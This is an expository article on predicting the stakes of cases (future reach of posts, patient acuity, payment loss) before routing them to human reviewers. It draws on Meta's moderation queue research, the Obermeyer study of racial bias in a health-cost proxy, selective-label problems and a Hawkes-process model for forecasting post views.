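# Predicting the Stakes: Estimating Reach, Urgency and Loss Before Routing Cases to Human Review

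## Why the stakes of a case must be estimated before it is routed

In human review, a person checks an automated decision before it takes effect or soon afterwards. Organizations rely on it where software handles far more cases than their staff could check, such as posts on a social network, payments through a bank, or patients waiting for emergency care. The *primary classifier* is the model that makes the main decision on a case, such as whether a post breaks the rules or a payment is fraudulent. *Routing* is choosing which cases a person reviews and in what order.

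Reviewers are scarce, so it makes sense to give them the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. But most of that harm has not yet happened when a case is routed. Nobody knows yet how many people will see the post, whether the patient will get worse, or how much of the money the bank will recover, so the harm has to be estimated. This estimate is the *stakes score*, and the model, rule or human procedure that produces it is the *stakes model*.

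### How Meta orders its review queue

Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, has published the criteria by which it orders posts for review. It needs an order because it has far more posts than its reviewers can read. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for the second quarter of 2023, when it had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer.

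According to a Meta page last updated in November 2024, three factors determine which content human reviewers see first. They are severity, meaning how likely the content is to lead to harm online or offline; virality, meaning how quickly it is being shared; and the likelihood that it breaks the rules.

The wording of the virality factor matters because Meta can measure how fast a post is being shared but not how many people will eventually see it, and the harm depends largely on that total. A post can spread fast for an hour and then stop, or spread slowly for a day until a large account shares it. In January 2022, Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* instead emphasized future reach, giving priority to violating viral content with "the potential to reach a large audience".

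Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, went the other way, shifting its focus from how fast illegal content spreads to how many users see it. In its consultation draft on illegal content, Ofcom asked services to order their reviews to stop the audience of an illegal item from growing exponentially. In the December 2024 code, it dropped the word "virality" and asked large or multi-risk services to consider the item's severity, the likelihood that it is illegal, and how to minimize the number of UK users who encounter it. Ofcom's consolidated draft of June 2026 keeps that text.

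Meta's engineers have described a formula that also looks ahead. Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, define the value of taking down a violating post, which they call its integrity value, roughly as

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity.

Severity is a number that Meta assigns to each type of violation, with zero for a post that breaks no rule. The constant keeps a severe post with a tiny audience from being overlooked. A violating post does damage while it waits for review, so the engineers send reviewers first to the posts whose integrity value is changing fastest, as measured by the speed of predicted views.

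In a trial in August 2021, a new ranking method based on this formula raised total integrity value by 13 percent with the same number of reviewers, although the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 25.2 percent. Both the ranking and the measure of success use predicted views, so a bad view forecast could send reviewers to the wrong posts and still make the result look good.

### Routing by uncertainty

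A more traditional way to pick cases for human review ignores consequences. The primary classifier assigns a probability to each answer, and people receive the cases where it is least certain. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) traces this approach to Chow's rejection rule, which allows a classifier to abstain when it is uncertain. Later work, called "learning to defer", trains the classifier together with a second component that decides when to hand a case over.

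Content moderation systems usually use two thresholds. Software removes a post if its expected harm is above the upper threshold, leaves it up if its expected harm is below the lower one, and sends posts in between to human reviewers. Lykouris and Weng explain that human review is most likely to reverse the machine's decision on borderline posts, provided that harm varies equally around the average for every kind of post. Often the variation is unequal, and a kind of post that is harmless on average may still include some very harmful examples. Reviewers may do more good there than on borderline posts that are all similar.

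Many systems mix this approach with attention to consequences. In *How We Review Content* (2020), Facebook managers King and Gotimer wrote that software may remove a post when a violation is nearly certain, and that less certain cases go to reviewers in an order based on virality, severity and likelihood. Ofcom's code also mixes the two. Its general rule on the order of review concerns reach and severity, but for software that matches images against known child sexual abuse material, it says people should first review the matches most likely to be false.

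### Confident errors

Routing by uncertainty catches a mistake only if the classifier was unsure when it made it. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) gives a sense of how far that goes. The model in question answered 1,218 test prompts and got 7.3 percent of them wrong, or about 89. Setting aside the least confident fifth of the answers removed some 64 of those errors, and the error rate among the remaining 975 answers fell to 2.6 percent. That is a large gain for a simple rule. But 25 wrong answers were still there, more than a quarter of the original total, and their confidence gave no reason to check them. The 427 most confident answers contained no errors, so a stricter rule could have caught everything, at the price of deferring nearly two thirds of the prompts. (The experiment deferred prompts to a larger model and not to people, which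 makes no difference to the errors left behind.)

A *confident error* is a wrong output given with such high certainty that nothing marks the case for checking. How many of these errors go unreviewed depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, found that human review reduces the error rate faster for models whose confidence ranks their errors well. This ranking ability is separate from *calibration*, which is how closely a predicted value matches the average outcome among cases given that prediction. A standard correction improved calibration for every model in the benchmark without changing any labels. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) found that language models misjudge their own chance of being correct, in ways that differ from model to model.

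A classifier can be confidently wrong because it works from a limited set of features, and two posts with the same features get the same score even if one of them is vicious. Avadhanula and colleagues give the example of users who, after the European football championship final, racially abused Black players with emojis that are harmless in other contexts. A classifier trained before that wave would probably have scored such posts as harmless with high confidence. Meta's staff had to write a special rule to detect the emojis when they appeared together with talk of football.

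### Routing by stakes

If certainty cannot reveal these errors, the routing rule needs another signal, and the stakes of the case are the natural candidate. Under a rule based on stakes, a person checks a very large payment even when the classifier is almost sure that it is genuine. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) proposes such a scheme for banks. Software acts alone on reversible, low-stakes matters, staff review intermediate cases afterwards, and a person must approve actions above a threshold before they happen. The software is barred from some actions altogether. The paper leaves the threshold values to future work.

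The case for such rules is partly economic. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) separates the risk that an answer is wrong from the value of having someone inspect it, a distinction that matters once review time runs short. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat escalation as a comparison of expected costs. In a simple version, where reviewers always get the answer right, a case deserves review if

(1 − p) × L > c,

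where p is the probability that the classifier is right, L is the loss if it is wrong, and c is the cost of a review. The left-hand side is the *expected loss*: the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by the money lost if it happens.

If a review costs $5 and the classifier's confidence is 99 percent, a possible loss of $100 gives an expected loss of $1, so review is not worth the money. A possible loss of $50,000 gives an expected loss of $500, so review is worth it. If the classifier is overconfident and its 99 percent should have been 90, the expected loss in the $50,000 case rises to $5,000, but the decision stays the same. Skipping review in that case would make sense only if the classifier were right more than 99.99 percent of the time. When the possible loss is large enough, the routing decision hardly depends on the classifier's confidence, which is why routing by stakes looks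 like a remedy for confident error.

Estimating stakes helps less when the score also depends on the classifier's verdict, as it does in many working formulas. At Meta, likelihood of violation is one of the three published factors, and the system that Avadhanula and colleagues describe ranks only posts that a risk model has already flagged. A post that every model rates as harmless never enters that queue, however large its audience. A rule that sent every post with more than a million views to a human reviewer would catch it, but would take up a lot of reviewers' time.

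The other weakness is that the inequality treats L as a known number. For a great many cases it is a guess.

Estimating stakes before routing matters more as companies cut back on reviewers. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside contractors for content enforcement over the next few years, while people would keep a key role in the "highest risk and most critical decisions". In June, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company wanted to hand over more than 90 percent of review work for some formats to AI by the end of the year. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that Meta employees have since described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes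 than humans on average. That may well be true, but such an average gives a wrongly deleted holiday photo the same weight as a missed threat.

### What is visible and what someone has to forecast

The stakes of some cases are clear from their type, so no forecast is necessary. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* gives two examples of such decisions that stay with people: final rulings on appeals over disabled accounts and legally required reports to law enforcement. The stakes of posts, patients and payments are harder to judge, because the facts available at the time of the decision cover only part of the harm.

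| Case | Visible at decision time | Must be forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Social media post | Views and shares so far | *Reach*: the number of views it will receive over a stated period |
| Patient | Vital signs, symptoms | Deterioration, which bears on *acuity*: how urgently the patient needs care |
| Payment | Amount, type of payment | Final loss, after any recovery and any further payments |

An exact figure already on record, such as the amount of a payment, can mislead more than a rough estimate of the likely loss, because it may measure the wrong thing. A small payment may be a thief's first test of a stolen card, and a patient with normal vital signs may be about to collapse. Recorded figures are tempting to use because they are available at once, whereas a predicted loss is uncertain and takes work to produce.

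Meta uses both forecasts and counts of a post's audience. Its cross-check system gives some flagged posts a second review before removal, to prevent wrongful takedowns. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, the ranking for this second review includes "predicted reach". A separate system uses the number of views, among other inputs, to decide how many reviewers must look at the same case. *QUEST* (2021), a paper on simulating Facebook's review queues, already mentions a tool that predicts a post's popularity over any chosen period and suggests that its forecasts could set the order of review.

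### Two posts

A small example shows what happens when the forecast is wrong. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) starts with the goal of minimizing views of rule-breaking posts. Nobody knows whether a post breaks the rules until a person reviews it, so the paper multiplies views by the predicted probability of a violation. In this example, two posts would be equally severe violations if they broke the rules, and a reviewer has time for only one.

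Post A has a 0.5 chance of violating and 1,000 predicted views, so its priority is 500. Post B has a 0.1 chance and 200 predicted views, so its priority is 20. The reviewer takes Post A. Post B then receives 2,000,000 views. Had the formula used that number, Post B's priority would have been 200,000, or 400 times that of Post A.

The primary classifier may have made no mistake. Its score of 0.1 for post B may be perfectly calibrated, with nine out of ten such posts being fine. The error is entirely in the view forecast, which was too low by a factor of 10,000. Routing by uncertainty would not have helped either, because post A's score of 0.5 is the most uncertain possible.

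A system that keeps updating its forecasts has another chance to send post B to human review. B overtakes A once its predicted future views pass 5,000, and a reviewer may reach it as it rises. How soon that happens depends on the reach model, and people will already have seen the post by then. If the forecast is never updated, B stays in the *low band*, the cases whose stakes scores are too low for human review. King and Gotimer said that Facebook's reviewers would be less likely to look at low-severity reports about posts that few people see or share.

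Even a queued case may never be reviewed. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's rulings, describes an example in its decision *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label*. The original post had about 100,000 views, and Meta had queued it for fact-checking, but the queue was so long that the fact-checkers never got to it.

Meta could count post B's two million views afterwards, but it would not know whether the post had broken the rules unless someone reviewed it.

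## Deciding what the stakes score should predict, and finding outcomes to learn from

In the example of the two posts, the forecast for post B failed because it was far too low. An accurate stakes score can also fail if it measures something other than the harm that matters. Whoever builds a stakes model has to choose its *target*, the quantity it will predict, and then find past cases where that quantity was recorded. The records are worst for the most serious cases, because organizations act on those cases, which changes how they turn out.

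### One queue, six targets

Suppose three posts are waiting for one reviewer, and each is equally likely to break the rules.

- An old insult has had 900,000 views. It will get another 20,000, all within 24 hours.
- A fake cure has had 5,000 views. People searching for the illness add 3,000 a day, or 90,000 over the next 30 days.
- A new insult from a small account has had 100 views and will get 200 in the next 24 hours. Over 30 days it will probably get 1,000 further views, but there is a 5 percent chance that a large account shares it and the figure is 3,000,000.

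One view of the fake cure does ten times as much harm as one view of an insult. A platform could plausibly choose any of these targets:

| Target | Old insult | Fake cure | New insult | Review order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total views, past and future | 920,000 | 95,000 | 151,050 | Old insult, new insult, cure |
| Mean further views, 30 days | 20,000 | 90,000 | 150,950 | New insult, cure, old insult |
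| Mean further views, 24 hours | 20,000 | 3,000 | 200 | Old insult, cure, new insult |
| Median further views, 30 days | 20,000 | 90,000 | 1,000 | Cure, old insult, new insult |
| Chance of over 1,000,000 further views | 0 | 0 | 5% | New insult, then a tie |
| Mean further views, 30 days, times severity | 20,000 | 900,000 | 150,950 | Cure, new insult, old insult |

Each target gives a different order, and each post comes first under two of them.

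The stakes score should predict the harm still to come, not past views, which no reviewer can undo. But even expected remaining harm can overstate the value of reviewing a case now if it can be reviewed later. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* shows this with an example. A text post causes 2 units of harm in each of five periods, for a total of 10. A new video causes 3 units in the first period, and then either stops causing harm or causes 6 units in each of the next four periods, with equal probability, so its expected harm is 15. Ranking by expected remaining harm puts every new video ahead of the text post. It is better to review the text post first, wait one period to see whether the video spreads, and review the video only if it does.

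The right time horizon depends on how long a case will wait if the reviewer passes over it today. A platform that clears its queue every day needs the 24-hour forecast, but if a post that is passed over will never come up again, the platform needs the 30-day one. In *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons*, Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues (2022) object that much of the research on viral posts predicts a post's final audience, which gives little idea of urgency. Their model, built at Meta, can forecast views over any period.

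The choice between mean and median matters for posts because a few of them get most of the views. The expected-loss formula requires a mean, but a mean that depends on rare, enormous values is hard to estimate. Engineers therefore often predict the logarithm of views instead, as Haimovich and colleagues do. If a model minimizes squared error on the logarithmic scale, converting its forecast back into views gives a figure much closer to the median. For the new insult, that figure would be about 1,500 views, a hundredth of the true mean. Typical posts may still be ranked in roughly the right order, but the rare post that could do great harm is ranked too low.

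One compromise is to cap the target. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems* has its model predict further views only up to a ceiling, set at the 99th percentile of total views. In a set of 14,041 YouTube videos, the ceiling was about 9.9 million views, and the root mean square error on test videos (a measure of typical error size) was 416,019 views with the ceiling and 1,867,245 without it. Part of that improvement is automatic, because the ceiling removes the values that produce the largest errors. The ceiling also makes a forecast of 10 million views the same as one of 500 million, which does little damage unless reviewers can't reach every post near the ceiling, when it does a good deal.

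The chance that harm will exceed a limit is a suitable score for harms that change in kind at some point, such as when a patient dies. Someone has to choose the limit, and the score ignores any harm below that limit. In the table, it does not distinguish the fake cure from an insult that has almost run its course.

Only the last row is an attempt to measure harm itself. The others use views as a *proxy*, a stand-in that is easier to record. Meta, YouTube and Snapchat all judge their moderation by the share of views that go to violating content. This is sensible for most content, but it counts every viewer alike, so a threat that only its victim reads counts as one view.

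### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

The standard example of a wrong proxy comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

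Ideally, a hospital would choose the patients whom the program would help most. That means estimating the effect of extra care on each person, which is difficult, so health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most. The manufacturer then used next year's medical spending as a proxy for sickness. This was reasonable because sick people cost more on average, insurers already hold the figures, and the program was partly meant to save money.

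The researchers obtained the scores, inputs and later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The hospital's system automatically identified patients for the program if their score was above the 97th percentile. If a patient's score was above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctor to consider enrollment. The score did not prompt anyone to review patients below the 55th percentile.

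Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26.3 percent. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anemia and cholesterol at any given score. To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a fairer cutoff by replacing the healthiest White patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

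Yet the researchers found that the score was well calibrated for cost, its own target. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The problem was that cost reflected illness differently in the two groups. Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The paper points to practical barriers such as transport and time off work, mistrust of the health system, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but this could not remove the disparity because it was in the target itself.

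The team then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target, and compared the top 3 percent of patients under each.

| Target used in training | Share of all costs in top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
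| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models look similar on ordinary measures of accuracy. The model trained on illness captured almost as much avoidable cost as the model trained on total cost, but it nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group.

Doctors saw each patient's records but did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Random selection among patients with the same score would have made that share 18.3 percent, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

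The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the target with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

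A later paper, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), covers what to do when no better target is available. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel trained two models to predict cost, using the synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. They then counted how many high-need patients each model found, defined as those who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. One model used 128 measures of current health. The other added past spending and demographics, for 150 inputs in total, and predicted cost better but found fewer high-need patients, whatever the size of the program. The paper's general rule is to leave out an input if, among otherwise similar cases, it rises with the proxy (here, cost) and falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. Applying the rule takes some knowledge of the true outcome, so the paper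 advises collecting it for a small subset of cases, even one too small to train a model.

A small sample may also be enough to reveal a wrong proxy. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) estimate how much data a neural network needs to learn the patterns in each group of patients who share a label. If "high risk" means the same thing for Black and White patients, the two estimates should match. With 1,024 records, 3 percent of the data, they differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the label was total cost, and did not differ significantly when it was chronic conditions. However, someone must choose the groups to compare in advance, and the test would miss a proxy that fails all groups equally. The researchers also already knew which of the two labels was the bad one.

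Some developers have caught the problem before deployment. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes an algorithm that predicted how long patients would stay in hospital, so that case managers could concentrate on those likely to leave soon and free up beds. The algorithm predicted longer stays for people from poorer zip codes, which would have directed help away from them, so the developers abandoned it.

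### How acting on a case hides its outcome

Medical spending was at least recorded for every patient, but better targets often have no usable record because someone intervened. A *hidden outcome* is a result that nobody observes, or that changes, because the system acted on the case.

If software removes a violent video after 500 views, the database stores 500 as its final audience. When engineers later train a reach model on the stored counts, the video becomes an example of something few people watch. Similarly, when a nurse rates a patient with a dangerous infection as urgent, the patient gets antibiotics at once and goes home three days later, so the record shows a mild course. A bank that blocks a $40,000 transfer to a fraudster records a loss of zero.

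The distortion can be large enough to reverse the order of cases. Suppose that violent videos of a certain kind would reach 100,000 people each if the platform left them alone, and that software removes 99 out of 100 after 500 views. The average audience on record is

(99 × 500 + 1 × 100,000) / 100 = 1,495.

Dangerous posts look less harmful in a platform's data when the platform is better at removing them. If ordinary holiday videos average 2,000 views, a model trained on these records will rank the violent videos below them. If the software had caught only 90 out of 100 violent videos, their recorded average would have been 10,450 views, and the model would have correctly ranked them above the holiday videos.

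The forecast may do no damage as long as the software keeps catching these videos. But when the primary classifier misses one, for example because the uploader has altered it, the reach model was supposed to be a second way to get it to a human reviewer, and that model now predicts a small audience.

Researchers call the wider problem *selective labels*, meaning that whether an outcome is recorded depends on an earlier decision. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart disease prediction, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with defining it for machine learning in 2017. Medical statisticians had described a related problem, verification bias, by 1983. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, nobody learns how many of the others had the disease, and estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy can be wrong. Outside medicine, the usual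 example is bail. Courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant would commit a crime if released, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that detention prevents that outcome from being observed.

With bail, the outcome is obviously missing. The records of posts, patients and payments are easier to misread, because each contains a number that looks like an outcome. The 500 views and the zero loss are real measurements, but they include the effect of the intervention.

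Repeated retraining can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models whose decisions determine which cases they receive next. It shows that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model arbitrarily far from the one that would be stable if all outcomes were visible. In its example, a range of models accept exactly the same type of case, always with the same outcome, so the new data contain nothing to correct them.

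A reach model does have one source of correction, because if it wrongly ranks a dangerous post low and nobody removes the post, the database records all the views it gets. A patient wrongly ranked low who deteriorates in the waiting room provides the same kind of correction, but in both cases it comes only after the harm.

### Violating posts and their missing views

A model of violating views needs to know both whether a post broke the rules and how many people would see it if it stayed up. The platform usually knows whether a removed post broke the rules, but not how many people would have seen it. For a post that stayed up without review, like post B, the platform usually knows how many people saw it but not whether it broke the rules.

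*Scheduling in Queueing Systems*, first released in May 2025 and revised in November 2026, explains why such posts are scarce. When a platform identifies a violation itself, it should remove the post quickly, which cuts the view history short. When it learns of a violation much later, through user reports or its own measurements, it has the full history. But each of these posts is a moderation failure, so an efficient system leaves few of them.

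The paper gets around the shortage by splitting the target in two. One model estimates the probability that a post violates, using posts that people have labeled. Another forecasts views, using the enormous number of posts that are live on the platform. The stakes score is their product, as it was for posts A and B:

probability of violation × expected views.

The quantity the platform actually wants is slightly different:

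probability of violation × expected views if the post violates.

The two agree if violation and views are independent, meaning that violating posts get as many views as other posts that look the same to the models. The paper states this assumption and says that it was not formally tested. In defense of the assumption, the paper notes that earlier research trained a virality model on non-violating and randomly sampled posts.

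That research, by Haimovich and colleagues, used 100,000 public posts from October 2020 that Facebook's moderators had reviewed and found not to violate, along with 200,000 random public posts from November 2019. It followed both sets for up to two months. All the posts came from pages, which belong to companies, celebrities and other public entities, not ordinary users' accounts. According to the paper, removal truncates a post's history and makes it unusable for training models with a fixed or infinite horizon, which is consistent with the choice of cleared posts. Data from cleared posts doesn't show that violating posts spread in the same way, so this precedent gives the independence assumption little support.

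Suppose the models cannot tell the posts in a group apart. One in ten violates and would get 50,000 views, while each of the others would get 1,000. The true expected number of violating views per post is 0.1 × 50,000 = 5,000. A view model trained on complete histories for the whole group would predict the average, 5,900, and multiplying that by the 0.1 chance of violation would give 590. But complete histories come only from posts that nobody removed. A model trained on those would predict about 1,000 views, and the product would be 100, one-fiftieth of the true value.

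The assumption fails whenever something the models do not measure affects both violation and spread. The details that make a false rumor shocking may both help it spread and break the rules. Racist abuse after a football match can reach a large audience because millions of people are already discussing the match. The score can also be too high. If a platform shows suspicious posts to fewer people, violating posts will get fewer views than similar harmless posts. Better inputs reduce the error, which comes only from the part of the connection that the inputs don't capture.

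The paper includes a simulation in which the probability of violation is related to views. Posts whose audiences faded slowly had an average violation probability of up to 49 percent, against 40 percent for those that faded fastest. The proposed ranking method still beat existing ones, with 0.6 to 6 percent fewer violating views. This is a mild test because the simulation decided at random whether each post violated, using its predicted probability. Among posts with the same predicted probability, violation was therefore unrelated to views, and the product formula was still correct by construction. A harder test would make violating posts spread differently from other posts with the same predicted probability.

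The paper also describes training one model directly on violating views, which would avoid the assumption, but does not use this approach because of the data shortage.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is a *holdout*, a small random set of cases on which the organization deliberately does not act. A platform would leave some violating posts up and record their full audience. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems* mentions that platforms may keep such sets, which are costly and small. Because the posts are chosen at random, the results hold for violating posts in general, which no other remedy guarantees.

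The experiment exposes people to content that the platform knows is harmful. If 1,000 held-out posts average 5,000 views, that is five million views. This may be defensible for spam or mild insults, but not for incitement or child abuse, where the stakes are highest. Stopping the experiment once a post passes a set number of views limits the harm, but the platform again can't see how large the largest audiences would have become. Small holdouts also miss rare events. If one violating post in 1,000 goes viral, a holdout of 500 has a 61 percent chance of containing no viral posts.

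A hospital could not ethically leave a random group of urgent patients untreated to learn what happens to them. A bank has more freedom because it can let a few suspicious payments through, cap their size and refund any customer who loses money.

Posts that a platform discovers late can substitute for a holdout. Their histories are complete, and collecting them exposes nobody to further harm. But the sample is biased because it contains only posts that both software and users initially missed. A post that millions see is more likely to be reported, so posts with small audiences may be overrepresented. Drawing posts at random for review, whatever their views or reports, avoids that particular bias.

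Another approach keeps the cut-off histories and treats them as partial information. If a video is removed after three hours with 500 views, we know how fast it grew in that time and that its total would have been at least 500. A model that can forecast over any period can be trained on those three hours, whereas a model of 30-day totals has to discard the video. This approach works if removal decisions depended only on information that the model also has, such as the speed of sharing, but fails if moderators acted on something else that also predicts growth. If the platform removes every post of some kind within a day, no method can learn from its records how those posts would have spread on the second day. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* lists learning view histories from such censored data as an open problem.

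Statistical adjustment runs into similar limits. One method, known in lending as reject inference, fits a model to the cases with known outcomes and uses its predictions to fill in the rest. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses this kind of extrapolation and makes clear that the data cannot settle the answer without further assumptions. The usual assumption is that the recorded features account for the earlier decision. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that adjustment is infeasible where unrecorded factors influenced that decision, as when a doctor orders a test because a patient looks pale. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) write in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for sample selection often fail even with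 complete records. One reason is that giving extra weight to cases with known outcomes requires having some such cases of each kind.

Differences between reviewers can supply a few of the missing outcomes. If posts are assigned at random, and a strict reviewer removes a type of post that a lenient one leaves up, the lenient reviewer's cases show what would have happened if the removed posts had stayed up. A long review queue has a similar effect, because otherwise identical posts stay up for different lengths of time. Neither helps with posts so flagrant that every reviewer removes them at once.

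When an outcome can't be observed, experts can estimate it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients whose treatment decisions determine whether anyone observes their recovery. It scores a model in the usual way on patients whose outcome is certain. For the others, it compares the model's predictions with specialists' judgments of what would have happened, which it describes as imperfect but clinically meaningful.

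De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a version that takes less effort because it uses decisions already on file. Where experts consistently make the same choice about a type of case, that choice can serve as the label. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a combination of expert decisions and observed outcomes in simulations modeled partly on a child maltreatment hotline, where staff see an outcome only if they decide to look into the call. The combination performed best in every scenario except the one designed to make it fail. In practice, experts can agree and be wrong, and a label built from their agreement then preserves the mistake. As at Obermeyer's hospital, doctors who see the full record do not necessarily correct a bad score.

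Expert judgment is better suited to predicting patients' outcomes than to predicting what removed posts would have done, because neurologists have watched many similar patients recover or fail to recover, while moderators have no comparable experience. Moderators can usefully judge severity, but to predict reach, a platform has little choice except to train on separate data and rely on independence.

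The platform can at least check how badly that assumption fails. A few hundred violating posts with complete histories, from late discoveries and holdouts in the milder categories, are too few to train a forecasting model but may be enough to compare actual views with predicted views. If violating posts typically get three times the predicted audience, the platform can multiply its forecasts for suspected violations by three and watch whether the ratio changes. The estimated ratio will be least reliable for the rare viral posts and for the most serious categories, where no holdout is acceptable.

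## Forecasting how many people will see a post

A large platform may need a reach forecast for every flagged post, and a new one each time the post's audience changes. The forecasts therefore have to be accurate without using much compute. Haimovich and colleagues designed their model at Meta for this purpose. It is a Hawkes process, or self-exciting process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Hawkes processes are also used to model earthquakes, where one shock can set off others.

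### How views lead to more views

For a post, the events are views. Someone sees the post and shares it, some of that person's friends see it and share it again, and each view slightly raises the number of views per hour. The effect of each view then fades. If it fades exponentially, the forecast has a simple form:

expected new views = (current rate / α) × (1 − e^(−α × time))

The current rate is views per hour at the moment of the forecast, and α (alpha) is how quickly growth dies away. Over a long period the second bracket approaches 1, so the total number of further views approaches the current rate divided by α.

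Suppose two posts are each getting 2,000 views an hour, but one fades faster than the other.

| Forecast | α = 0.1 per hour | α = 0.02 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Further views in the next hour | 1,900 | 1,980 |
| Further views in the next 24 hours | 18,200 | 38,100 |
| Further views in total | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Views per hour a day from now | 180 | 1,240 |

Over the next hour, the two posts' views differ by only about 4 percent, so a platform that only counts views would have trouble telling them apart. But the second post will eventually get five times as many further views as the first.

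The difference can come from how many new views each view directly sets off on average. In the model, α is the rate at which a view's effect fades, multiplied by one minus this average. Suppose the effect fades at 0.2 per hour for both posts. If each view sets off 0.5 others, α is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1. If each sets off 0.9, α is 0.2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.02. At 0.95, α would be 0.01 and the post would get 200,000 further views. Small errors in the average cause large errors in the forecast when it is close to one, as it is for posts that keep spreading for a long time.

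The exponential form was chosen partly for speed. It makes the current rate a sufficient summary of the post's history, so the computer does not have to go back through every past view. An older model that does, a version of SEISMIC, took up to 4,000 times as long for posts with millions of views as for posts with a handful. Another took minutes for a popular post, while the Hawkes model took less than a second.

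The form also fits the data fairly well on average. Across the Facebook posts that Haimovich and colleagues followed, new views fell roughly exponentially over several days, with daily ups and downs, and the median post had 95 percent of its views within about three days. Individual posts can be much less regular. One post in the paper had several bursts of views, some soon after it appeared and others days later. The formula cannot predict a late burst because its expected rate only falls, so a platform has to run the forecast again once the burst has begun.

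### The two learned predictions

The model uses two numbers for each post, which come from two sets of decision trees trained on past posts. One set predicts how many further views the post will get over a fixed reference period, such as a day. This prediction replaces a measured current rate. The other set predicts α. The formula then scales the first forecast to any other period. If the trees predict 18,200 views over 24 hours and an α of 0.1, the forecast is about 9,000 views for six hours and 20,000 for a week.

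Nobody can observe α directly, so the engineers had to estimate it for each training post. One of their methods divides 1 by the average time between posting and a view. If that average is ten hours, the estimate of α is 0.1 per hour.

The best reference period depends on how far ahead the model forecasts. Models using three or six hours did best in the first few hours, but those using one or three hours made poor long-range forecasts. Combining reference periods of six hours, one day and four days worked well for longer forecasts. Beyond 24 hours, the combined model was about as accurate as separate models trained for each period.

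Both sets of trees use the same 1,889 inputs. The engineers measured each input's importance by scrambling its values and seeing how much accuracy fell.

| Type of input | Importance for views over the reference period | Importance for α |
|---|---|---|
| Views of the post itself | 53% | 26% |
| Views of the page's other posts | 9% | 32% |
| Facts about the page, such as its number of followers | 16% | 32% |
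| Shares, comments, reactions and ratios between them | 11% | 6% |
| Content of the post | 1% | 2% |
| Other inputs, such as the post's age | 10% | 2% |

The content inputs are features like language, media type and the number of people mentioned, so the model has almost no information about what a post means. When a post is new and has hardly any views, the forecast depends mostly on who posted it. A dangerous post from a small account will therefore get a low forecast until its views start to climb.

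### What the accuracy figures mean for routing

Haimovich and colleagues tested the model on final view counts, using posts that moderators had cleared.

| Posts | Median percentage error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.565 | 0.821 |
| Under 1,000 views | 0.651 | 0.713 |
| Over 1,000 views | 0.552 | 0.796 |
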